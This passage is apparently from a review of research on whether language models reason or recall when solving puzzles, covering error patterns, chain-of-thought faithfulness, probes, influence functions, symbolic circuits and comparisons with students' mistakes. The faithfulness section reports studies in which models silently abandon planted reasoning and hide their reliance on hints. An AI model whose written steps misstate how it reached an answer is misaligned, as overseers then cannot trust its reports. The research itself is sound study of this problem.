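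*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a later paper from the Swiss university EPFL and Apple itself, shows that errors can concentrate on particular moves rather than occurring at random. Pushkin and Abbé gave models the optimal strategy for two of the original puzzles and asked for one move at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move. In Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting can't correct those moves, because the wrong answer wins. GPT-5.2, run at low reasoning effort, showed a similar pattern with 15 checkers of each colour.

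Each model seems to apply the rule correctly in most positions and misapply it in a few particular ones. These errors did not accumulate over a long text, since each call started afresh. The difficulty of certain moves alone doesn't explain them either, because different models failed on largely different moves. When Pushkin and Abbé had o4-mini also predict the next eight moves wherever its votes disagreed, it could solve the puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour, up from 11. Working out where a move led apparently helped it correct the mistake.

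These experiments cannot show which puzzle sizes were in the chatbots' training data. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, controlled for this by training two small language models on the same four puzzles at sizes 1 to 7 and testing them at sizes 8 to 10. The better model solved 97% of new Blocks World puzzles at the trained sizes and 81% at the larger ones, so it had learned something more general than a set of solutions. However, the larger puzzles averaged only about nine moves, compared with six in training.

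On the other three puzzles, the models failed almost completely even at the sizes they had trained on, so their zero scores on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles don't show how length affects performance. The failures may also be weak evidence about chatbots, because the models had only 42 Tower of Hanoi puzzles for training and validation and were thousands of times smaller than a current chatbot.

### Longer puzzles and newer models

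The models in Apple's test are now old, and the number of steps a model can carry out has changed quickly. Sinha and colleagues measured this with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list pairing common words with numbers, then a series of words whose numbers it had to add up. The longest series that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time in a single reply was 120 steps for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If errors were independent, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be making about one error per 540 steps and GPT-5 about one per 10,000.

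The researchers also found that when they planted wrong totals in the earlier turns of a conversation, models without thinking made more errors later on, even the larger ones. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This makes it less likely that a single early mistake ruins a reasoning model's later answers, at least when it starts its thinking anew in each turn. Adding numbers is a limited test, though, because the order of the additions doesn't matter and the model never has to choose what to do next.

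Models can now solve harder versions of Apple's puzzles, but they still have a limit. Gemini 3 Pro solved most of Corrêa and colleagues' Blocks World tasks, some of which were very large. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), all the models solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided total collapse at the fourth. In the same test's puzzles about measuring out water with jugs, every model was perfect up to the third level, only Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at the fourth, and none solved the fifth.

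*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) gives a broader picture, using puzzles that have no famous solution to recite. It tested 51 models on 300 puzzles of 20 types, most of them from the Japanese tradition that popularised sudoku. In norinori, for example, the solver shades cells in a grid so that every outlined region contains exactly two shaded cells and every shaded cell touches exactly one other shaded cell. Each puzzle has a single solution. The puzzles are on a community website, but members consider it bad manners to post solutions, so the models are unlikely to have trained on them.

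Models released before late 2024 solved almost none of the puzzles, and o3 solved 3.0%. Scores rose steeply from November 2025. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking solved 27.3% in a single reply, and GPT-5.2 solved 27.0% at its highest reasoning setting. With no reasoning, GPT-5.2 solved 0.3%. The 27.0% score is probably too low, because 35% of requests at the highest setting failed before returning an answer, mostly after two to three hours.

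Letting a model make moves and check the board for broken rules helped further. On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2's solve rate rose from 20.2% to 56.0%. The checks showed which rule the model had broken and where, but not how to fix it. Even so, 49% of the puzzles were not solved by any model in either mode, and GPT-5.2 solved only a third of the sudokus. Waugh ran each test once and has no human scores for comparison.

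The number of moves in a puzzle's solution accounted for only 9% of the variation in how often models solved it. How much a standard compression program could shrink the list of moves accounted for 39%. A list shrinks well if it repeats itself, like the 197 crossings of the 100 pairs, and models did better on puzzles with such solutions. Long solutions that repeat a pattern mainly test reliability, which has improved greatly. Models still have difficulty when each move needs a fresh decision, even if the solution is short.

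## Whether the written steps and internal workings carry out the reasoning

Right and wrong answers are only indirect evidence of how a model works. To study the process more directly, some researchers have edited the steps a model writes, traced its answers to documents in its training data, and altered the computation inside the network while it runs.

### Editing a step to see whether the answer follows

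A chain of thought can look like a derivation even when the written steps don't determine the answer. The degree to which they do is called faithfulness, and a common way to test it is to change a step. Suppose a chatbot is calculating (7 − 4) × 7 and writes 7 − 4 = 3, then 3 × 7 = 21. A researcher changes the 3 to a 5 and lets the chatbot continue from there. If it now answers 35, its answer depends on that step. If it still answers 21 and doesn't mention the error, it probably got the answer another way. The equation solver that wrote out every equation usually passed this test by carrying planted mistakes forward.

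Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, ran a more elaborate version on twelve open reasoning models. They used 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code, logic and law. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a particular wrong answer. The model being tested solved the problem normally, then started again with the flawed argument already in place as the opening of its own thinking. The researchers kept only the cases where this argument contradicted the model's original thinking. They called the model faithful on a problem if it met three conditions:

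- In the normal run, the thinking and the final answer support the same conclusion, or the model explains why it changed course.
- The same holds for the run that begins with the flawed argument.
- The flawed argument changes either the conclusion of the model's thinking or its final answer.

By this standard, the models were unfaithful in 49.7% of cases. Faithfulness ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. By subject, it ranged from 24% on code to 70% on legal decisions, with mathematics at 28%. Most failures came from the run with the flawed argument, when the model dropped a line of reasoning without saying why. Han and colleagues think these silent corrections are common in mathematics and code because one error is enough to block the solution, whereas a legal question can have several defensible answers.

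Chains that contradicted their answers were comparatively rare in the normal runs, so the overall figure doesn't mean that half the chains a user reads do this. The third condition is also harsh because, as defined, a model fails if it openly identifies the planted error and returns to its original answer, which is what a good reasoner should do.

More worryingly, adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered faithfulness in two families of models, from 60% to 46% in one and from 61% to 51% in the other. The rewards depend mainly on the format and the final answer, so a model can earn them even if its steps lead to a different answer. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, Han and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy and faithfulness, so a correct solution to a puzzle does not guarantee that the written steps produced it.

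Editing the written steps may be too lenient a test of whether a model relies on them. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) replaces a model's internal representation of one step with that of another, then checks whether the answer changes to the exact value the swap should produce. It reports that text editing overstates faithfulness, though the more capable of its two models did better on the stricter test.

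Neither method detects an influence that the steps leave out. For example, a model can use a hint about the answer in the prompt without mentioning it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews research finding that models trained with reinforcement learning disclose their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time.

### Taking the steps away

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, removed steps instead of changing them. They tested three smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 on 250 school arithmetic problems in 11 languages. After each model wrote its full chain of thought, the researchers cut the chain off at various points and made the model answer immediately. With no steps, the largest model still solved about 20% of the problems on the first attempt in English, French and Chinese.

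Liu and colleagues conclude that the written chain mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed. This conclusion is stronger than the figure supports, because the model failed about four in five problems without any steps. Accuracy did rise well before the answer appeared in the text, but a half-finished chain can already contain most of the intermediate results. For example, a model that has just written 7 − 4 = 3 needs only one more multiplication to reach the answer.

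The problems are public, so the models could also have memorised some answers. To check this, the researchers took the problems that a model could solve without steps and changed one number in each. In English, the largest model gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts on 32% of the altered problems without steps, and on 20% when it could write steps. About a tenth of all the changes left the correct answer the same, so these figures overstate recall. The comparison also doesn't measure how often the model found the new answer. When the problems were paraphrased instead, the model still solved 81% of them without steps, which is better evidence against recall of exact wording.

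On harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, models rarely reached the correct answer early in the chain. The largest model's accuracy in English, averaged over all the cut-off points, was 18%, compared with 75% on the easier school problems.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in two much larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The study trained a probe, a small program that predicts the final answer from the model's activations (the numbers its components produce as it processes text). On easy questions that mostly tested recall, the probe could predict the answer long before a reader of the chain could. Using the probe to stop the model early saved up to 80% of the tokens on these questions, with similar accuracy. On difficult multi-step science questions, it saved at most 30%. *Beyond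 the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that reasoning models often settle on an answer well before the chain ends, and that the remaining steps leave that answer's probability unchanged.

But a successful probe doesn't prove that the model has decided on an answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) looked at moments when a small reasoning model was about to mention a multiple-choice option that it would later reject. The probe identified the upcoming option 79% of the time and the model's eventual answer only 30% of the time. One of the controls failed, so the paper treats the result as a description of the data rather than as proof.

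Despite these doubts, it is fairly clear that written steps are poor evidence of reasoning on a problem the model can solve without them, but better evidence on a hard problem that it gets wrong when they are removed.

### Helpful steps that have nothing to do with the problem

Kambhampati's group, which had earlier renamed the blocks in planning problems, tested whether written steps need to be correct to be useful (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Semantics*). The group trained small models from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The written steps in the training data came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* scores each cell by adding the number of moves from the start to an estimate of the distance to the goal, and explores the cell with the lowest score next. If a cell is 4 moves from the start and the goal is 3 columns and 4 rows away, its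 score is 4 + 3 + 4 = 11. Because the algorithm is exact, a program can check every step a model writes.

One model trained on 500,000 mazes with only their solutions. Another also got the correct A\* steps for each maze. A third got each maze with its own solution but the A\* steps for a different maze. The table shows the percentage of new mazes each model solved.

| Training data | Same type of maze as in training | Mazes with many short dead ends | Mazes with long corridors | Caves with loops |
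|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct steps and solutions | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Another maze's steps and solutions | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The model trained on shuffled steps never wrote a valid search, yet it did about as well as the model trained on correct steps. Reinforcement learning then raised its score on the familiar type of maze to 99.5%, compared with 89.6% for the model trained on correct steps. In a second pair of models, trained on a different type of maze, reinforcement learning raised the score of the model trained on correct steps from 56% to 89%, while the share of its correct solutions that followed a valid search fell from 81% to 43%.

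The length of the steps was also a poor guide to the work involved. On the type of maze it had trained on, the first model with correct steps wrote more when the search was longer, but on another type, length was unrelated to difficulty. Long chains, such as o1's on rare ciphers, are therefore weaker evidence of effort than they might seem.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue from such results that people should stop calling these tokens reasoning or thinking. They point out that DeepSeek trained R1 further partly because an earlier version mixed English and Chinese in its steps. A chain can therefore be readable because of training, and its readability is little evidence of how the model uses the text. They make the same objection to treating the "aha" in some of R1's responses as a moment of insight. But Boppana and colleagues found that such turning points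 occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted sharply, so they seem to be more than a learned mannerism.

The maze results show that steps can help even when they are incorrect. One possible explanation is that each extra token gives the model another round of computation to use on the maze, whatever the token is. But the content of steps may still matter in some cases. When GPT-4 had to write asterisks in place of decoded letters, its accuracy on ciphers fell roughly to what it was without steps. On the familiar type of maze, 97.7% of the correct solutions from the model trained on correct steps followed a valid search. That model may well have used its steps, even though another model solved mazes without meaningful ones.

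### Which documents an answer depends on

If chatbots solved problems by recall, documents containing the answers should strongly influence what they write. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's answer would change if one document were removed from its training data. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model without each document, which takes far too much computation. The estimate combines how training on the document would shift the model's parameters with how that shift would change the probability of the answer.

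They calculated the influence of 5 million training documents on the answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. A typical factual question asked for the tallest mountain in the world. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, linear equations and the slope of a line through two points. For the points (1, 2) and (4, 11), for example, the slope is (11 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 3.

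| Question type | Answer among the 500 most influential documents, 7B model | Same, 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

For the slope questions, the influential documents often showed how to calculate a slope. One was a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line from any two points. Documents with a general procedure for slopes were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, although the numbers were different. Answers to factual questions mostly depended on separate sets of documents, and each document typically had more influence.

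The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the answers could have been in the rest of it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did contain the results of individual steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but the documents containing them had little influence. The researchers also left out the effect of later fine-tuning, and the problems were much easier than most puzzles.

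The study is good evidence that models don't solve these problems by recall, and it supports the idea that they learn methods they can apply to new numbers. It doesn't settle whether they can reason without a familiar method, because a function for computing slopes is a clear example of a solution template.

### Memorising puzzles while learning to solve them

Recall and general methods can also develop together. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, using knights and knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth (a knight) or always lies (a knave). Suppose Ada says, "Ben is a knave," and Ben says, "We are both knights." If Ben were a knight, his statement would be true, so Ada would be a knight too. But then her claim that he is a knave would also be true, which is a contradiction. Ben is therefore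 a knave, and Ada, who told the truth about him, is a knight.

Suppose Ben instead says, "At least one of us is a knave." If he were a knave, this would be true, and knaves can't tell the truth. So Ben is a knight and his statement is true, which makes Ada the knave. The method is the same, but anyone who repeats the old answer will get both people wrong.

The researchers define a memorisation score based on such changes:

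score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles still solved after a small change).

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and 36 of those 90 after a small change. Its score is 0.9 × (1 − 36/90) = 0.54, because it solved 54 of the 100 puzzles only in their original form.

A high score does not prove memorisation. A model that reasons unreliably, with a 70% chance of solving any puzzle, old or new, would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 without remembering anything. Comparing scores on training puzzles with scores on new ones is more informative, and scores were generally higher on the training puzzles.

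Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on puzzles with two to eight people, usually 1,000 puzzles of each size. GPT-4o-mini solved nearly all of its easier training puzzles, and the memorisation score on the eight-person training puzzles reached about 50%. Changing the names or the order of statements lowered accuracy less than changing a statement did. Redefining knights as the liars lowered accuracy the most, to near zero, presumably because the models kept using the word's usual meaning.

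At the same time, both models got better at puzzles they hadn't seen. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally improved their performance on other sizes too. The memorisation score rose during training, but the models also became more likely to still solve a puzzle after it was changed. Both can happen because the score multiplies accuracy by the share of solved puzzles that the model fails once they are changed. Suppose a model first solves 40 of 100 puzzles and fails 70% of those after a change, for a score of 0.28. Later it solves 90 and fails 50% of those, for a score of 0.45. The number of puzzles it can solve only in their original form has risen from 28 to 45, even though it handles changes better.

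The improvement didn't require written steps. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers only, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. Guessing would succeed 0.4% of the time, because eight people can be knights or knaves in 256 ways. After Llama3-8B was fine-tuned, a probe of its middle-layer activations could also classify statements about a puzzle as true or false with nearly perfect accuracy, much better than before the fine-tuning.

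Other models in the study trained on faulty steps. GPT-4o-mini still improved when the steps were in random order or one was replaced with a step from another puzzle, but it learned more slowly and solved fewer new puzzles than with correct steps. Faulty steps also helped in the maze experiments, but here correct steps helped more.

The results weaken a common argument about contamination. If a model fails on an altered version of a puzzle it has seen, it probably relied on memory for that puzzle, but it may still have a method that works on others. (Fine-tuning on a single type of puzzle is an extreme case, and o1 could already solve 86% of the eight-person puzzles without it.)

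### A circuit for abstract rules

Researchers can also look for the method inside the network by studying circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. The most important components here are attention heads, which select relevant earlier tokens and pass on information from them.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a very simple kind of puzzle in the open model Llama3-70B. Each prompt has two complete examples of a rule and one incomplete example, such as:

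- lamp frog lamp
- tin moss tin
- oak pen …

The rule is ABA, meaning that the third word repeats the first, so the answer is "oak". Under the other rule, ABB, the third word repeats the second, and the answer would be "pen". The words are random, so no association between them can help. The model got 95% of these puzzles right, and Yang and colleagues found that it used three groups of heads:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, compare the words within each example. At the second "lamp", they look back to the first "lamp" and pass on mainly its position, which marks the word as an A.
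2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, look at the third place in the earlier examples. They find an A there each time and predict that an A comes next.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in the later layers, find the word that plays the role of A in the incomplete example, which is "oak".

To test this account, the researchers copied activations from one prompt into another. For example, a second prompt might follow ABB, beginning "frog lamp lamp" and ending "pen oak …". Its answer is also "oak", but here "oak" is a B. The researchers ran the first prompt and replaced the output of certain heads with what those heads had produced for the second prompt. If the heads carried the word itself, the answer would stay "oak". If they carried the role, the model should move towards "pen", the B in the first prompt and the wrong answer to both. Swapping the output of the symbol abstraction and symbolic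 induction heads did move the model towards "pen". The researchers identified the retrieval heads with a different pair of prompts, which had the same rule but different answers.

As the researchers disabled more of the heads in any one group, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. To get the same effect with other heads in the same layers, they had to disable nearly all of them. The symbolic induction heads were mostly different from the ordinary induction heads known from earlier research, which find a previous occurrence of the same token and copy whatever came after it.

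This is close to in-context reasoning as defined here, because the rule and the words both come from the prompt. Yang and colleagues argue that it contradicts the description of language models as approximate retrieval engines, and for this task their case is strong. But the variables were not perfectly abstract, since the heads that handled them also kept some information about the particular words. That could be one reason a puzzle's content affects a model's accuracy even when the logic stays the same.

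### What more examples in the prompt change

A model might build such a circuit as it reads the examples, or it might already have the circuit and need the examples only to activate it. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tracked the three groups of heads in three smaller open models as the number of examples increased from zero to ten. In Gemma 2-2B, accuracy on the ABA rule was 17% with one example and 99% with ten. Largely the same heads contributed throughout, but their individual contributions grew up to eightfold. The growth was similar for letter-string analogies.

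Wessel then copied the activations of these heads from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one, which raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. Even when the prompt was just two words, with no examples to indicate a rule, copying activations from the symbolic induction and retrieval heads raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. Given the same two words, the model answered with the first if the activations came from an ABA prompt and with the second if they came from an ABB prompt. Copying from random heads had almost no effect.

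In Llama 3.1-8B, activations from the symbolic induction heads worked just as well when the ten examples used completely different words. They had about two-thirds of their usual effect in one of the other two models and about half in the other, so some models represent the rule more abstractly than others.

These results suggest that the examples strengthened the signal in a procedure the models had already learned in training, rather than teaching them a new one. If puzzle solving generally works this way, a chatbot can apply a rule it has just been given, but only through mechanisms it has already learned.

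### From small open models to chatbots in use

A model can also get the same answers without such a circuit. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules. In one version, every word in a vocabulary of 100 appeared only as an A or only as a B during training. The networks got nearly all ordinary test problems right, but failed when the researchers reversed the words' roles, because they had learned which words went with which role instead of learning the rule.

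More varied training data made the symbolic solution more likely. The researchers measured it by swapping the internal signal for A with the one for B and counting how often the answer switched to that of the other rule. With 100 words and two rules, the answer switched 5% of the time when the networks first became accurate, compared with 95% with ten rules. With much longer training, the two-rule networks also developed the symbolic solution. The effect of variety fits the earlier experiments on combining operations, where it also seemed to matter.

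This evidence shows what ordinary training can produce, but much less about what a particular chatbot does with a particular puzzle. The circuit studies used models with between 2 billion and 70 billion parameters, on problems the model answers in one word without writing any steps. A current chatbot may write thousands of tokens on a puzzle, and has gone through reinforcement learning that these experiments did not include. Li and Webb say it is unclear how their findings extend to large models trained on mixed data, and their networks developed only the first of the three groups of heads that Yang and colleagues had found.

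Outsiders also can't run the same tests on the leading closed chatbots, because swapping activations requires access to the model's internal numbers. Editing the written steps is difficult too, because some developers have safeguards that prevent it. When Han and colleagues instead presented the flawed argument in a conversation, the models often treated it as the user's reasoning.

The importance of variety suggests one way the same chatbot could work differently on different puzzles. Its training text is far more varied overall than these artificial data sets, which should favour general methods. But nearly every copy of a famous riddle has the same conditions and answer, so training on that riddle does little to make the model learn more than the answer.

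## Whether the mistakes resemble those of human learners

A chatbot's mistakes are also evidence of how it works. Two solvers with the same score may miss different questions, or miss the same question in different ways. For example, the solution to 2(*x* + 4) = 18 is 5. A pupil who multiplies only the first term in the brackets gets 2*x* + 4 = 18 and answers 7. Another expands the brackets correctly but miscalculates 18 − 8 as 11 and answers 5.5. If a chatbot also answers 7, it may be using the first pupil's faulty rule.

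A chatbot that makes the same mistake as a human learner could have picked it up from its training text, since web pages contain pupils' mistakes as well as correct solutions. A shared mistake is therefore better evidence of a shared process when the question is new and the mistake follows from how the solver handles the question.

### Wrong options on multiple-choice tests

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) makes the most direct comparison with students. The researchers collected 3,202 four-option questions from three educational platforms, in subjects from mathematics and biology to reading comprehension. At least 50 students had answered each question, and they got 60.5% right on average. The researchers gave the same questions to ten open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and recorded the answer letter to which each model gave the highest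 probability.

When the smallest Qwen model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong option 51.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the largest Qwen model. The Llama models ranged from 49.2% to 54.2%. Picking one of the three wrong options at random would match the students' most common error a third of the time.

Students choose different wrong answers, so a model can resemble them without always picking the most common one. In an example from the paper, 30% of students choose one wrong option, 20% another and 15% the third. Of the students who get that question wrong, 46% (30/65) pick the most common wrong option. If the real questions are similar, the models' wrong answers match the students' most common one about as often as a typical student's do. A second group of students would have provided a firmer benchmark.

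But models and pupils could agree without sharing a misunderstanding. Test writers design wrong options to be tempting, often by working out what a common error would produce, so a question about the equation above would probably offer 7. A model that can't solve the equation may still choose 7 over 5.5 because most textbook answers are whole numbers, and some pupils may guess the same way.

The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the full text of an option without the other options present. The match with students then fell to between 38.7% and 43.7%, so much of the agreement seems to depend on comparing the options. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk point out that students compare options too. The lower figures may also understate the similarity, since the probability of a text depends partly on how common its wording is.

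The increase with model size is also hard to interpret. The smallest Qwen model got 1,781 questions wrong and the largest got 435 wrong, so the two percentages are based on different sets of questions. The questions that a large model still gets wrong may be those with an especially tempting wrong option.

### Trick questions

Open questions are a stricter test because the solver has to produce the error without seeing it in a list. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) used 150 short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. It fills half the cave on day 59, but many people halve the time and say 30.

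| Solver | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| Humans | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Earlier and smaller models mostly gave wrong answers other than the tempting ones, and some were nonsensical. The tempting errors became common only once models could follow the question, and they nearly disappeared with ChatGPT. The models' mistakes therefore resembled people's only during one stage of development. At the peak of that stage, GPT-3 made the tempting errors more often than people did.

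An earlier version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), includes a problem in which a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the processor costs $40 more than the cooker. The cooker costs $80, but GPT-3 subtracted 40 from 200 and answered $160. When the researchers removed the "more than" phrase from problems of this type, GPT-3 got all of them right, so the phrase that misleads people had also misled GPT-3. The researchers had written new versions of the problems, so GPT-3 is unlikely to have copied the particular wrong answers, though it could have learned from its training text to subtract in such problems.

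Writing out its reasoning explains only part of ChatGPT's improvement. When Hagendorff and colleagues told ChatGPT-4 to answer without doing so, its accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%. GPT-3's accuracy on the doubling problems rose from 12% to 92% after it saw seven solved examples, since the answer is always one day less than the total. ChatGPT may have learned similar templates for trick questions in training. That would fit the later results on altered riddles, where models answered as if there were a trick when there was none, while people more often missed real tricks.

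*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* found fewer human-like errors on other tests, even in the older models. Most wrong answers did not follow a known human bias. GPT-3.5 had the largest share of responses that did, at 21.7%. The 80% for GPT-3 may therefore be partly due to the choice of problems, each of which has one obvious trap.

### Believable conclusions

People also find an argument more convincing when they believe its conclusion. Suppose all nurses drink tea and some tea drinkers are tall. It doesn't follow that some nurses are tall, because the tall tea drinkers may all be in other jobs. Many people would accept the argument anyway, but reject it with "toddlers" in place of "tall".

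Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, found this bias in both people and models, using newly written arguments. Even among arguments of the same kind, those that people got wrong more often tended to be harder for the models too.

The models' mistakes differed from people's on a second task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. People tend to choose the D and the 3, the two cards named in the rule. The models were right more often than people. When they were wrong, they made this matching error less often and were more likely to choose a card like the F, which is irrelevant to the rule. However, some of their errors looked more human when their answers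 were scored differently.

Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the shared bias. Models may copy faulty inferences from the people who wrote their training text. Or relying on belief may be useful to both people and models, since most of the conclusions that people meet and models have to predict are true. The second explanation is closer to what "learner-like" suggests, because the bias would be a side effect of learning from a world where believable conclusions are usually right.

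In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) found that a model's internal signal for "this argument is valid" resembles its signal for "this statement is true". Adding the signal for truth could change a model's verdict on an argument's validity. A model that confuses the two concepts will be biased even on arguments it has never seen, without having stored anyone's wrong verdicts. The confusion could still come from human text.

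Writing out steps reduced the bias in both models and nearly removed it in Qwen3-14B. When Qwen3-14B answered directly, it was 21 percentage points more accurate on problems where belief and logic agreed than on problems where they conflicted. With a chain of thought, the difference was about one point. For the older Qwen2.5-32B, the difference fell from 35 points to 10.

### What newer models get wrong

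Reasoning models also seem to respond less like people on problems where strict logic and everyday interpretation give different answers. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) reports that they tend to give the strictly logical answer, while models without reasoning tend to give the everyday one. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested for several human biases and found that models mostly erred in the opposite direction to people. The exception was anchoring, in which an estimate shifts towards a number seen earlier. Overall, reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning.

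Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, tested chatbots on 21 multiple-choice questions about relative motion. The questions were unpublished, so the models could not have seen them. They put each question to each model 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89%, and GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched off, 73%. The 267 first-year physics students who had taken the same test averaged 62%.

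The paper lists the most common wrong option for each question. In the 20 cases where a model made at least one error, its most common wrong option matched the students' in only 7, about what guessing would produce. In the four cases where a model chose the same wrong option at least 70% of the time, the students' most common wrong option was always a different one. On a question about the speed of a drone as seen from a passing boat, roughly 84% of students were right, while GPT-5.2 was wrong all 30 times.

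That failure is weak evidence of how GPT-5.2 reasons, because the model misread the drawing and then applied the physics correctly to its misreading. Most of the models' errors were of this kind. GPT-5.2 also made some physics errors, for example on a question about a pendulum in free fall, where it again favored a different wrong option from the one students favored. With reasoning switched on, it got the pendulum question right every time, but its score on the drone question stayed near zero.

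### Different solutions to the same puzzle

As models make fewer errors, comparing their correct answers with those of human learners becomes more useful. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, make 24 as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4, as (1 + 2 + 3) × 4 or as (1 + 3) × (2 + 4). If models and people work in the same way, they should favour the same solutions.

For *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) wrote 270 puzzles with three to eight valid solutions each. In the main study, 104 American adults attempted 100 of the puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered each of these 100 times at low reasoning effort, and were told to give the first correct answer that came to mind. Another 417 people attempted the remaining puzzles, which tested how changes in presentation affected answers. The researchers discarded wrong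 answers and compared how often people and each model chose each solution.

The distance between two solvers is the share of one solver's choices that would have to change to match the other's. If people split 40–30–30 between three solutions and a model splits 90–10–0, the distance is 0.5. The average distance between people and a model was between 0.45 and 0.54, while any two models were 0.32 to 0.38 apart. People were closer to an even split among the solutions, at a distance of 0.30, than to any of the models.

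The next table shows how varied the choices were, from 0 for always giving the same solution to 1 for an even spread.

| Puzzle | Humans | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Shortest path through a maze | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Placing rooks that don't attack each other | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
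| Finding a safe or mined cell in Minesweeper | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Placing a digit in a small sudoku | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

One reason for caution is that a hundred runs of GPT-5.6 Sol all come from the same solver, while a hundred people may each have different firm habits. People who solved a puzzle and then a rotated or reflected version of it tended to give corresponding answers, which is some evidence of such habits. The 30 runs per model in the physics test have the same limitation.

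But repetition can't explain why models from three companies resemble one another. Any two models had the same favourite solution on 54% to 68% of the puzzles, whereas each model shared people's favourite on 43%. Asking the models to answer like a human participant did not reliably bring their choices closer to people's.

Within each type of puzzle, the ones that took people longest were usually the ones on which models wrote the most reasoning tokens. But the ranking of the puzzle types was partly reversed. Making 24 was the slowest task for people and took the models the fewest tokens, while mazes took the models the most.

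The result most relevant to learning is that solving a related puzzle first influenced which solution people chose but had almost no effect on the models. The comparison isn't quite fair, since people solved the two puzzles one after the other and the models received both in one image.

### Teaching a model to make students' mistakes

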